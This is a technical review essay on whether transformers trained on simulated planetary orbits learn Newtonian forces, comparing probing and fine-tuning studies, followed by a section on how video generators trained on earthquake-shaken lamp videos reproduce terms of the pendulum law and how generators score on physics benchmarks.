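The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets that do not pull on one another. It recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions in a plane, at weekly intervals in half of the sequences and six-month intervals in the rest. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The team cut each axis into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a separate token, like a word, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Compared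 with guessing that the planet stays where it is, the transformer's squared error is about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,100 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

The orbits have many sizes and shapes, so they rule out a spring-like law, which the single circular orbit that Yuan and Liu describe does not. But a network could predict them without ever computing a force, by copying the procedure that Vafa and colleagues used to generate them. They ignored the planets' pull on one another, which makes every orbit exactly an ellipse, and solved Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a known ellipse at a given time.

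### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues test what a model has learned by how it generalises from little data. Their simplest example is a model trained on sequences of moves along a row of five squares. Starting from the first square, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second. The test goes as follows:

1. Give every square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences. Fine-tuning is further training that can change all of the model's weights.
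3. Record the labels $\hat y$ that the model gives to new sequences.
4. Repeat with fresh labels, 100 times in all.

If the model generalises by square, it will give two sequences that end on the same square the same label every time, and will often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. The team measures these two properties separately:

$$\text{respecting states}=P(\hat y_i=\hat y_j\mid\text{same state}),$$

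$$\text{distinguishing states}=1-P(\hat y_i=\hat y_j\mid\text{different states}).$$

They rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every sequence the same label is perfect on the first measure and useless on the second. The team also tested models of the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the position on the board. These are the scores for the transformers:

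| Task | Training before the test | Respecting states | Distinguishing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five squares | None | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five squares | Predicting moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | None | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Predicting moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

By these measures, the transformer gained nothing from learning to predict Othello moves, even though 99.9 per cent of its top predictions were legal. The team plausibly attributes this to the training task. Predicting the next move only requires knowing which moves are legal, and many different boards allow the same moves, so the model never has to learn to tell those boards apart. It distinguished them less well (0.46) than boards that allow different moves (0.63).

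The two measures also miss differences in how well networks transfer to new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformers to tell which colour had more pieces, the one trained on moves was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent. They state that models with better scores on their measures transfer better to such tasks, but they report the correlations without their signs. Calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations between combined score and accuracy on the three tasks are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better combined scores tended to transfer worse. The correlations are still negative, at about −0.5, without one untrained network whose combined score is far higher than the others'.

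In the orbit test, the state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The labels are weighted sums of these numbers. The team compares the fine-tuned transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The team plots this as a curve that departs from the ideal diagonal and gives no pair of scores to compare with those for Othello.

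### Five formulas for one force

The more famous result concerns the force itself, which in Newton's law is $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$ for a planet of mass $m_1$ at a distance $r$ from a star of mass $m_2$. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our own solar system, labelling 1 per cent of the points with the true force. The arrows it then predicted for the other points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each, and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the transformer's predictions:

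| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues infer that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This inference is too strong, because all five samples come from one fine-tuned network and one set of test orbits. The different formulas show only that no short formula fits the network's output well. The second formula is hardly a law, because if $m_1$ is in solar masses, its value never exceeds a thousandth and the formula is constant to within a few parts in a million.

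The comparison with the oracle also isn't quite fair. The force is proportional to $m_1$, which the oracle is given, but a planet's acceleration is $Gm_2/r^2$ and doesn't depend on its own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about $m_1$. The team reduced this problem by labelling two points on every test orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body's motion around the common centre reveals the masses, but the formula was still wrong ($m_1e^{-r}$). The mass doesn't matter for the arrows in our solar system, because the team scaled each planet's largest force to 1. Those arrows only have to point at the Sun and get longer as the planet comes closer, so failing to predict them is the most damaging of these results.

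In a smaller test, the team gave three general-purpose language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and 10 of the 450 force values, without saying what the values represented. Most of the predictions were poor, but this is little evidence about current systems. An agent in the benchmark by Wiemann and colleagues has since written an explicit law of attraction for a simulated two-dimensional world, though its task was to find one.

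### A map broken into tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random embedding of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the axis. The transformer has to learn from the orbits which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings in the released transformer and recovered each bin's coordinate with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. On an axis 100 AU long, this leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit becomes four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map cannot work out distances, and so cannot work out a force that depends on distance.

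They studied the problem on a simpler task, predicting sine waves, with $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens. In small networks, the part of the variance that the probe missed followed

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Halving the number of bins therefore divides the missing part by 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by 2.2. With 7,000 bins and far more data, the improvement was much slower. Fewer bins give a better map but coarser predictions.

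However, the map in the embeddings can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer predicts the next position very accurately, so its later layers must somehow take account of which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could exist in a nonlinear form that their probe misses.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues attributed that result to rollouts, in which small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. With tokens, rounding each prediction to a bin partly corrects such errors. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than the best choice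 of bins at every amount of training data they tried.

### Fitted ellipses and computed forces

The network still didn't represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then shortened its context, the stretch of past positions it can see. Their reason comes from mechanics. If $\Delta t$ is a short interval between positions and $\vec a_n$ is the acceleration at position $\vec r_n$, then

$$\vec r_{n+1}\approx2\vec r_n-\vec r_{n-1}+\vec a_n\,\Delta t^2.$$

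The last two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network can work out the acceleration from the present position. The team compared a context of 2 positions with one of 100. They fitted linear probes for "Newtonian" quantities (the size and components of the force) and "Keplerian" ones (the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach).

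| Quantities | $R^2$ with 2 positions | $R^2$ with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The change between these extremes was gradual. Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network computes forces, while the long-context network fits an ellipse and continues it.

This reading is plausible, but their evidence for it consists only of probes. If we rearrange the equation above, the acceleration becomes a weighted sum of three positions:

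$$\vec a_n\approx\frac{\vec r_{n+1}-2\vec r_n+\vec r_{n-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The network receives two of these positions and outputs the third. On orbits that bend only slightly between steps, a linear probe could therefore find the components of the force in almost any network that predicts well and keeps its inputs readable. The probe's score for the size of the force is better evidence, because the size isn't a weighted sum of the components.

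The two sets of quantities also contain much the same information. Because every star in these simulations has the same mass, two successive positions fix the planet's velocity, its velocity and position fix the whole ellipse, and its distance from the star fixes the force. Changing the context changed which quantities were easiest to read. One would have to edit the quantities to show which ones the network uses.

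In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars range from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a context of 2 would not have been enough. A planet with a given position and velocity curves more sharply around a heavier star, and the network needs at least a third position to estimate the mass. Rounding positions to bins makes this much harder. In a week, the Sun's gravity pulls the Earth 0.0145 AU away from a straight path, which is about the width of one bin (0.0143 AU). For a planet 5 AU from the same star, the deviation is a twenty-fifth of a bin. The force is almost undetectable in a few weekly positions, so the network has to combine many. Even with a perfect map, these tokens would have pushed the network towards fitting a curve to a long history.

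*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another kind of model in which Kepler's third law also appears. The model learned from simulated positions and velocities, and the frequencies in its representation fall with the orbit's size $a$ as $a^{-1.4991}$, close to the law's $a^{-1.5}$. But the orbits themselves repeat at these frequencies, so any model that tracks them accurately should contain the same pattern, whether or not it computes a force.

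### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it tests

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the test itself. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so poor results afterwards may mean that the fine-tuning destroyed a good representation. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, froze it, and fitted a linear probe for the force to the activations of its tenth layer. They then compared several methods on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range:

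| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen transformer | 0.91 | 25% |
| Neural-network probe on the frozen transformer | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 82% |

Full fine-tuning hardly changed the early layers, but the activations of the deeper layers had little in common with those before fine-tuning. Among the heavily altered neurons, the highest correlation with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the highest correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues call this the erasure of physical knowledge, but "erasure" is a strong word for a drop of that size. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which they say every planet orbits a star of one solar mass. That is true of the solar-system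 test, but the strange formulas came from the test with 9,000 systems, whose stars had many different masses.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to predict a simulated supernova but did so badly. As expected, the frozen probe failed to find the internal energy, with a correlation of at most about 0.2 and an average error of 140 per cent. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the error to 18 per cent, so it must have taught the network most of what the test then measured.

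### What the error bound guarantees

Internò and colleagues support their probe with a theoretical argument. Let $h$ be the activations, $W$ the weights of the probe, and $\Delta s$ the change in a physical quantity $s$ over one step. They assume that the network predicts the next position by adding a displacement $\Delta x$ to the current one.

1. If the prediction is accurate, a weighted sum of the activations gives approximately $\Delta x$.
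2. Over a short step, $\Delta s$ is approximately $\Delta x$ multiplied by the gradient of $s$, the rate at which $s$ changes with position.
3. The gradient differs from place to place, but a fixed probe has to use one average gradient everywhere.

This leads to the bound

$$E\lVert Wh-\Delta s\rVert^2\le C_1\epsilon+C_2K^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+O(\Delta t^4),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the network's prediction error, $K$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the spread of positions, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants.

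But the argument holds for any smooth function of position, including forces that play no part in the orbits. The pull of a spring is proportional to position, so its gradient is the same everywhere and $K=0$. The bound therefore guarantees higher probe accuracy for a spring-like force, which doesn't act on these planets, than for the gravitational force that does. A high probe score shows that the activations contain the planet's position in a usable form, but it can't show that the network has learned one law of attraction rather than another.

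For gravity, the bound also allows very large errors, because $K$ has to cover the worst case. The gradient of $1/r^2$ changes at a rate of $6/r^4$, which is more than a million times larger at 0.3 AU than at 10 AU. The bound concerns the change in the force, while the experiment measured the force itself. The orbit transformer also outputs probabilities for tokens instead of adding a step.

Two further controls would make the probe result more convincing. The first is to run the linear probe on a copy of the transformer with random weights, since even that copy can give the probe many nonlinear functions of position. The second is to use equally many labels for probing and fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues fitted the probe on the frozen transformer to 10,000 varied orbits but seem to have fine-tuned the transformer on the same few planets that Vafa and colleagues used, so some of the gap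 between 0.91 and 0.05 may come from the difference in labels.

The recovered formula is also only weak evidence for Newton's law. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave $0.1/r^2$ plus a sine term, but the masses don't multiply the $1/r^2$ term as they should. In another candidate from the same search, $1/(1/r+1.16)$, the force grows with distance.

In our solar system, the frozen probe did worst on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4. Venus's orbit is so nearly circular that its distance from the Sun varies by less than 0.01 AU, which is less than the width of one bin. The input contains very little information about that variation, so the low score is probably due more to the tokens than to the transformer.

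### Later evidence from a similar transformer

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, November 2026) reports results that make it harder to rely on frozen probes. The paper is mainly about improving forecasts, but its transformers have the same width and depth as the earlier ones and use 7,000 bins per coordinate. Four frozen versions forecast orbits fairly well, yet linear probes for acceleration on them had a normalised error of about 0.99, where always answering zero scores 1. The cosine between the predicted and true directions averaged about 0.2, where 1 is perfect and random directions average 0.

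This shows that good forecasts don't automatically make the force readable. It doesn't refute Internò and colleagues, because Christou and colleagues trained on 100,000 systems instead of 10 million, and the four versions encode a planet's successive displacements relative to its star.

They also repeated the fine-tuning test with 25 force labels per orbit. The average cosine was 0.34 for the plain transformer and 0.54 for a version that used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its representation of a planet would change. The plain transformer's score is less impressive than it looks. A planet on an elongated orbit spends most of its time far from the star, on one side of it, so an arrow that never turns is roughly right for much of the orbit. The best fixed arrow has an average cosine equal to the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how elongated it is. On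 one orbit with an eccentricity of 0.45, a version trained with force labels scored 0.37, and replacing all its predictions with their average raised the score to 0.39. A fixed arrow does even better on slow planets. In the finer recordings, which cover about nine years, Neptune moves through only 21 degrees, and a fixed arrow would score above 0.99.

There is also no sign that a transformer needs forces to forecast orbits well. Adding force labels to the original training raised the average squared error of the forecasts from 1.1 to 4.9 square AU, though the results varied so much between runs that the increase may be due to chance. Adding labels for angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the error to 0.14 square AU.

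### Three tests of three claims

| Team | What they did to the transformer | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Fine-tuned it on a few labels | How it generalises | No consistent force law |
| Liu and colleagues | Redesigned and retrained it | What a linear probe can read | Force, $R^2$ of 0.999 |
| Internò and colleagues | Froze it | What a linear probe can read | Force, correlation of 0.91 |

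All three results can be true at once. A transformer may contain enough information about position for a probe to compute the force, while fine-tuning on a few labels finds a different rule that fits them. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that turns a dataset into a prediction function. For them, fine-tuning is the behaviour under study, so the objection that it alters the representation partly misses their claim. They wrote that their method avoids asking what fixed representations encode. Vafa told MIT that the question was whether models had so far made the leap from prediction to understanding, not whether they ever could.

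Internò and colleagues are right that fine-tuning can't establish that the transformer contains no trace of Newtonian mechanics, which is how people usually interpret the result from Vafa and colleagues. Their own evidence doesn't establish that it does contain one. None of the three teams showed that a transformer uses a force when it predicts the next position. The test by Vafa and colleagues is the most relevant for someone who wants to adapt an orbit model to a new task with few labels, because it measures what happens when a model is adapted that way.

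### Does the right bias supply the physics?

Liu and colleagues describe their three changes as minimal. Using ordinary coordinates builds in the assumption that nearby numbers mean nearby places, which is useful for almost any physical quantity, and adding noise is a general remedy for unstable rollouts. But they chose the context of 2 because Newtonian mechanics is a second-order theory, in which position and velocity determine what happens next. This change therefore builds in knowledge that people got from physics.

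A short context still builds in much less than the law of gravitation. A network with the same context would presumably represent spring forces if it were trained on masses attached to springs. The context limits what the force can depend on, but the network has to learn the inverse-square relation from the data. Engineers can build in more. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, contrasts the generic transformer with a network that represents bodies and the forces between pairs of them, which makes the law recoverable. Lemos and colleagues (2023) built Newton's laws of motion into that network and inferred both the force law and the masses of the bodies from the trajectories.

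A more serious difficulty is how anyone would choose the short context without already knowing the answer. The long context gave better forecasts, because an error in either of two positions directly affects the estimated velocity, while a curve fitted to 100 positions averages such errors out. An engineer who picked the context with the lowest prediction error would therefore have rejected the network that Liu and colleagues call Newtonian. Someone studying an unknown system would need another reason to prefer that network, such as better predictions under new conditions. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to have this advantage but did not test for it.

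### Experiments that could decide

The dispute over fine-tuning is the easiest to settle. A test could use a single transformer, train a probe on the frozen model and fine-tune the model with the same labels, and include a copy with random weights for comparison. It should also test whether the probe can predict rival forces, such as $1/r$ and $r$. If the probe predicts them as well as $1/r^2$, its success is not evidence that the transformer learned Newton's law. Comparing the predicted force with the true one over a stated range of distances would be better than comparing formulas. Yuan and Liu define the recovery of a law this way and note that different expressions can describe the same law.

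One could test whether the transformer uses the force by editing its internal representation of the force. In six months, a planet 5 AU from a Sun-like star departs from a straight path by about 0.39 AU, so doubling the represented force should move the next predicted position about 27 bins further towards the star. If the prediction doesn't move, or moves in some other direction, the probe has decoded a quantity that the model does not use in that form.

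Another experiment would give a planet a sudden push. Suppose the planet has been circling at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, in units where one orbit takes 6.3. If a push along its path raises the speed to 1.2, the new orbit is an ellipse that takes 15.0. A model that computes the force from the present state should follow the new ellipse after one or two further positions, while a model that fits one curve to its whole history should keep mixing the new orbit with the old one. The network with a context of 2 can't keep mixing them, because the old orbit soon drops out of its context, so the test is informative only for models with a long context.

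Christou and colleagues ran one experiment of this general kind, adding a second planet that exerts no pull and so leaves the first planet's true orbit unchanged. The plain transformer's squared error for the first planet rose from 5.5 to 197 square AU. Repeating the planet's last known position gives an error of 5.1. A model that calculated each planet's motion from the pull of the star would have been unaffected. But this transformer had been trained on only one planet at a time, so the longer list of bodies may have disrupted its predictions whatever rule it used. The same experiment would be a fairer test of the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on systems of up to ten planets.

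## Testing a learned law term by term in video models

A sudden push would help show whether an orbit model computes forces. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran comparable tests on video generators. They simulated a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, trained six generators on the videos, then tested separately for each term of the pendulum law.

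### Why one overall score is not enough

A lamp on a rod of length $D$ that swings out to an angle $\theta$ moves sideways by $D\sin\theta$ and rises by $D(1-\cos\theta)$. For small swings these are roughly $D\theta$ and $D\theta^2/2$. Wide swings take longer than narrow ones, so the lamp falls behind an imaginary pendulum whose period is the same at every amplitude. After a given time, the gap is proportional to the cube of the amplitude. Halving the swing therefore halves the sideways movement but divides the rise by four and the gap by eight.

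Over two-second stretches of the training videos, the rise came to 5.8 per cent of the squared displacement of the swing, and the effect of the changing period came to 0.74 per cent. A model with a constant period would therefore be wrong by about 9 per cent of the size of the swing (the square root of 0.0074). Most of this error comes from the 1 per cent of stretches in which the lamp swings beyond 45 degrees, so it would be much smaller in an ordinary stretch. The best of the six generators had a median error of 23 per cent over whole 12-second clips. Its other errors were so large that nobody could tell from the total whether the nonlinear term was missing.

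### A lamp in an earthquake

Li and colleagues computed the lamp's motion from

$$\ddot\theta+2\zeta\omega\dot\theta+\omega^2\sin\theta=-\frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta,\qquad \omega^2=\frac{g}{L},$$

where $u$ is the sideways position of the ceiling and $L$ is the length of a simple pendulum with the same period. The damping $\zeta$ is 0.005, which shrinks a free swing by about 3 per cent per cycle. The term on the right is there because a ceiling that accelerates to the right leaves the lamp behind.

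The ceiling's motion came from running 91 recorded earthquakes through computer models of 15 buildings. This gave 5,206 12-second training videos, with eight lamp shapes and five lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Every video shows one lamp from the side, without perspective, on a black background. Each pixel covers 20.4 millimetres.

The six generators are existing models that normally turn an image into a video. Before the new training, none of them produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. The team froze their original weights and trained small added modules. Each generator received the first frame, a video of the moving ceiling with the lamp hidden, the ceiling's position 120 times a second, and two numbers describing the lamp's length. It produced two seconds of video at a time, continuing from the last two seconds of its output.

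The training objective penalised only differences from the correct video, measured in compressed form. An equation of motion produced all the videos, but the objective did not include that equation or penalise violations of it. Li and colleagues count a law as learned when the generated motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model. Bao's study of a DreamerV3 pendulum instead looked for a conserved quantity in the model's internal state.

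### Resonance, arc and softening

The linear part of the law makes the lamp respond differently to slow and fast shaking. Let $\Omega$ be the frequency of the shaking divided by the lamp's natural frequency. If we ignore damping and track a point at distance $L$ from the pivot, the lamp moves

$$\frac{1}{|1-\Omega^2|}$$

times as far as the ceiling. It follows slow shaking, swings widely near $\Omega=1$ (resonance), and moves only an eighth as far as the ceiling at $\Omega=3$. All six generators reproduced this pattern, and at resonance they were within 6 per cent of the correct response.

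The arc is a separate test because the ceiling moves only sideways and no input specifies how far the lamp should rise. A rigid rod requires a rise of

$$z=D-\sqrt{D^2-x^2}\approx\frac{x^2}{2D}$$

when the lamp is a distance $x$ to one side. The lamp rises at both ends of the swing, so $z$ oscillates twice as fast as $x$. In all six generators the timing of the rise was right to within about 4 degrees of phase. To check its size, the team measured how far the lamp strayed from its circle, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is a lamp that moves sideways correctly but never rises. Five generators stayed below 0.5. SANA-Video scored 0.64 for swings of 10 to 30 degrees. The effect is small in the picture: on a one-metre rod, a lamp rises by 6 centimetres at 20 degrees, or three pixels, and by less than one pixel at 10 degrees.

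Engineers call the effect that lengthens wide swings softening. The team kept the ceiling still and released the lamp from angles between 10 and 60 degrees. The correct period is 7.1 per cent longer at 60 degrees than at 10, which for a two-second swing is only about three and a half frames. With $R$ for the period at the wide angle divided by the period at 10 degrees, the score is

$$\eta=\frac{R_{\text{generated}}-1}{R_{\text{true}}-1},$$

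so a pendulum with a constant period scores 0 and a correct one scores 1. When the generators first received two seconds of a true swing, five of them had median scores between 0.60 and 1.32 at 45 and 60 degrees. SANA-Video passed only at 45.

| Generator | Average sideways error | Resonance | Arc | Softening, after two seconds of film | Softening, from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 18.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | In three of four seeds |
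| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 22.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 24.9 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kandinsky WM 1.0 | 25.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 62.0 mm | Yes | No | No | No |

A generator might have copied the period from the two seconds of film. To rule this out, the team replaced the film with a swing that ended in the same frame but had the period of a linear pendulum. Copying would have removed the softening, but $\eta$ fell by only 0.02 to 0.20, and this drop faded within six seconds.

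The pass marks are fairly generous, because a generator passes if its median result is closer to the true value than to the simpler approximation. It can therefore pass while reproducing little more than half of the effect. The softening test also can't identify the exact law. For example, a pendulum with the restoring force $\theta-\theta^3/6$ instead of $\sin\theta$ would score about 1.05 at 60 degrees, well within the range of the generators that passed.

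### Learning from 0.74 per cent of the motion

Softening is important despite its small size because a generator that learned only the linear swing and the arc would have had almost the same training error. Five of the six generators learned the softening anyway, so a term's small share of the loss isn't a good reason to assume that a model has missed it.

The 0.74 per cent figure makes the result look more surprising than it is. The examples are rare, but the effect is easy to see in them. If we count each training video as six stretches, about 300 stretches contained swings beyond 45 degrees. In such a stretch, a lamp with a constant period would be out of place by up to a quarter of its amplitude after a single swing.

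Video models don't seem to need pretraining on ordinary videos to learn softening, though the six generators could have picked it up there. Two other networks, trained from scratch on the lamp videos and borrowing only Wan's video compressor, both passed the softening test after two seconds of film. They were also the most accurate networks on test clips like the training ones, with errors about half of Wan's. But they failed sooner than the pretrained generators on other clips. Neither could keep the lamp's shape when it started from a single frame at 45 or 60 degrees, and both merged three lamps into one, while all six pretrained generators kept every lamp.

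### Changing the earthquake and the rod

In 24 new cases, Li and colleagues halved, switched or stopped the shaking after six seconds, which gave 63 altered versions unlike any training record. They compared the change in the generated motion with the change the equation predicts, and counted a version as correct if the error was less than half the true change. Wan got 60 of the 63 right, SANA-Video 27, and the others between 53 and 63. This is good evidence that the motion depends on the shaking, because a generator that replayed familiar clips would have continued as before.

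The team also gave the generators false lengths for the lamp. For one lamp, the false length would have changed the natural period by 17 per cent, but the period that best fitted Wan's motion changed by only 0.31 per cent. The generators evidently took the length from the picture. When two or three lamps of different lengths hung in one scene, each swung at its own period, although no training video had contained more than one lamp.

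### When the law is there but the lamp doesn't swing

Predicting the lamp's motion requires its current angle and velocity as well as the law, and a single frame doesn't show the velocity. Given one frame of a lamp at 60 degrees, Wan usually made it swing, with roughly the right period. HunyuanVideo and Helios left it motionless in mid-air in all 40 releases, though both reproduced the softening when given the film. All six generators made the lamp swing in nearly every release from 10 or 20 degrees.

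Li and colleagues conclude that the failing generators have learned the law but set up the wrong starting state. The missing velocity can't be the whole explanation, because gravity pulls on a lamp at 60 degrees whatever its velocity. I suspect the training videos are part of the cause. They all begin with the lamp hanging at rest, so they all fit the rule that the first frame shows the resting position. A generator that had learned this rule would leave a tilted lamp where it was. The distinction matters to users because a longer film may be enough to correct a wrong starting state, whereas a missing law requires more training.

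Errors also enter when a generator passes from one two-second stretch to the next, because its only record of the motion is the frames it has just produced. This is the propagation of the state, and the team tested it by replacing those frames:

- With the true frames, 61 to 76 per cent of the later sideways error disappeared.
- With the last true frame repeated, which keeps the position but removes the motion, errors were about ten times as large.
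- With true frames delayed by a twelfth of a second, five generators did worse than with their own output.

The average error grew almost in proportion to the number of stretches, whereas independent errors would have partly cancelled and grown with its square root. This happened partly because each stretch lagged slightly and the lag carried over into the next. The apparent damping also depended on when a new stretch started, rising up to twofold when Wan kept fewer than its 48 new frames each time.

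### Two rods and a rocking block

The team then trained one version of Wan on three systems: the lamp, a double pendulum (one rod hanging from another) and a block that rocks from edge to edge. For the double pendulum, the average error at the tip was 25.5 millimetres, compared with 121.6 millimetres from assuming that the rods simply moved with the ceiling. Both rods stayed on their arcs, and both resonances were at the right frequencies. The starting state mattered here too. A double pendulum has a slow and a fast pattern of swinging, and the fast one died out within about two seconds when the model was given a single frame, but continued when it was given two seconds of film.

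The generated block lifted off the floor at the right time, and its wide rocking correctly took longer than its narrow rocking. But a real block abruptly loses some speed each time its base hits the floor, and the generated block lost at most 31 per cent of the correct amount. The compressor didn't cause this error, because true videos still showed the full loss of speed after compression and decompression. Starting each stretch of video with true frames reduced the block's position error by about a fifth, but the loss of speed stayed below half the correct value.

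Li and colleagues suggest that impacts are hard to learn because they are brief, whereas softening acts throughout every swing. This is plausible but untested. Training on more impacts, or giving more weight to the frames around them, would show whether the amount of training signal is the problem.

### How released generators score

Most benchmarks test generators as their makers released them, without training on the system in question, and the results are much worse. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, compared pairs of objects in one scene, which avoids having to know the scale or the frame rate. For two pendulums with periods $T_1$ and $T_2$ and lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$, they set $F=T/\sqrt l$ for each and scored

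$$S=1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{F_1+F_2}.$$

A video in which two pendulums swing in time, although one is twice as long as the other, would still score 0.83. The best generator averaged 0.55 on pendulums, so many of its failures must have been cruder than ignoring the length. The 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2 had the best overall score, 0.42, although all six generators scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. Wan's success with the lamp therefore shows what training can teach it, but is little evidence of what it does without that training.

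Scores for newer generators are higher but uneven. Seedance 2.5, the best of eight generators in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), averaged 57.8 out of 100 over 40 tasks, while correct synthetic videos averaged 97.5 for physics. Every free-fall clip passed a check that the objects were present and continuous, yet the average score for free fall was 26.6. *PVBench* (2026) is broader, with 46 measures over 600 prompts.

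*PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a law in stages. It checks whether the right event happens in a scene, whether it changes in the right direction, and whether the numbers agree. The two strongest generators, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3, averaged 0.76 on numerical relations within one object's motion and 0.67 on relations between objects. Both made different objects behave too much alike. In the median video, Seedance kept 0.33 of the expected contrast and MiniMax 0.17, measured on a logarithmic scale. If one pendulum's period should be 1.41 times another's, these figures correspond to ratios of 1.12 and 1.06. The benchmark could still miss softening, because its formula for numerical agreement would give 0.93 to a pendulum that took equally long to swing through 10 and 60 degrees.

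Scores based on visual similarity can be misleading. *PhysResponse*, by a different team (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that a video repeating the first frame scored better than all ten generators on three measures of similarity to the correct video. The paper therefore matched each generated motion to simulations to find the gravity, friction or speed that would explain it. The recovered gravity barely depended on the gravity in the prompt. One MiniMax clip that should have shown the Moon's gravity fitted a gravity of 11.8 metres per second squared, more than the Earth's. Fine-tuning on simulated videos, with an added module for the numbers in the prompt, cut the error in gravity on new kinds of interaction from 140 per cent to between 40 and 69 per cent. Like the lamp study, this suggests that suitable videos can teach a model a good deal of physics without a physics term in the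 loss.

The scores in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) are mainly of historical interest, because newer generators have replaced the ones it tested. The best scored 0.66. Its comparison of starting conditions is still useful. The Cosmos-Predict2 generator scored 0.59 when given several frames, while single-frame generators scored 0.50. The paper also criticises benchmarks that compare a generated video with one real recording, because two real recordings of an object thrown slightly differently had an overlap in space and time of only 0.01.

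The best-known benchmark of that kind, Physics-IQ, allows for natural variation by filming every experiment twice. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited it in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear prompts or irrelevant movements in 57.6 per cent of its samples. The rankings of six generators before and after their corrections had a correlation of only 0.46. On the corrected version, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports a score of 45.5 per cent for its own generator, the highest of 17 in September 2026.

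### The fixed side view

The measurements in the lamp study are trustworthy because the camera has a plain view. Cui and colleagues show that if a falling ball also moves away from the camera, from 1.10 to 1.20 metres, a true ratio of 4 between two falls appears as 3.67. The arc test is especially sensitive to the angle of view. If the camera is turned by 30 degrees, the sideways swing looks 13 per cent smaller while the rise stays the same, so a correct lamp would seem to rise a third too far. The period would not change, so softening would be much easier to measure in ordinary footage.

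But the same view makes the task easier for the generators, which never have to pick out the lamp from a cluttered room, judge its depth or allow for a moving camera. Even small changes caused errors. The support was at the centre of the picture in every training video, and when the team moved it 75 centimetres away, only Wan and Kandinsky put it in the right place. The other four placed it between 7.5 and 29 centimetres too close to the centre.

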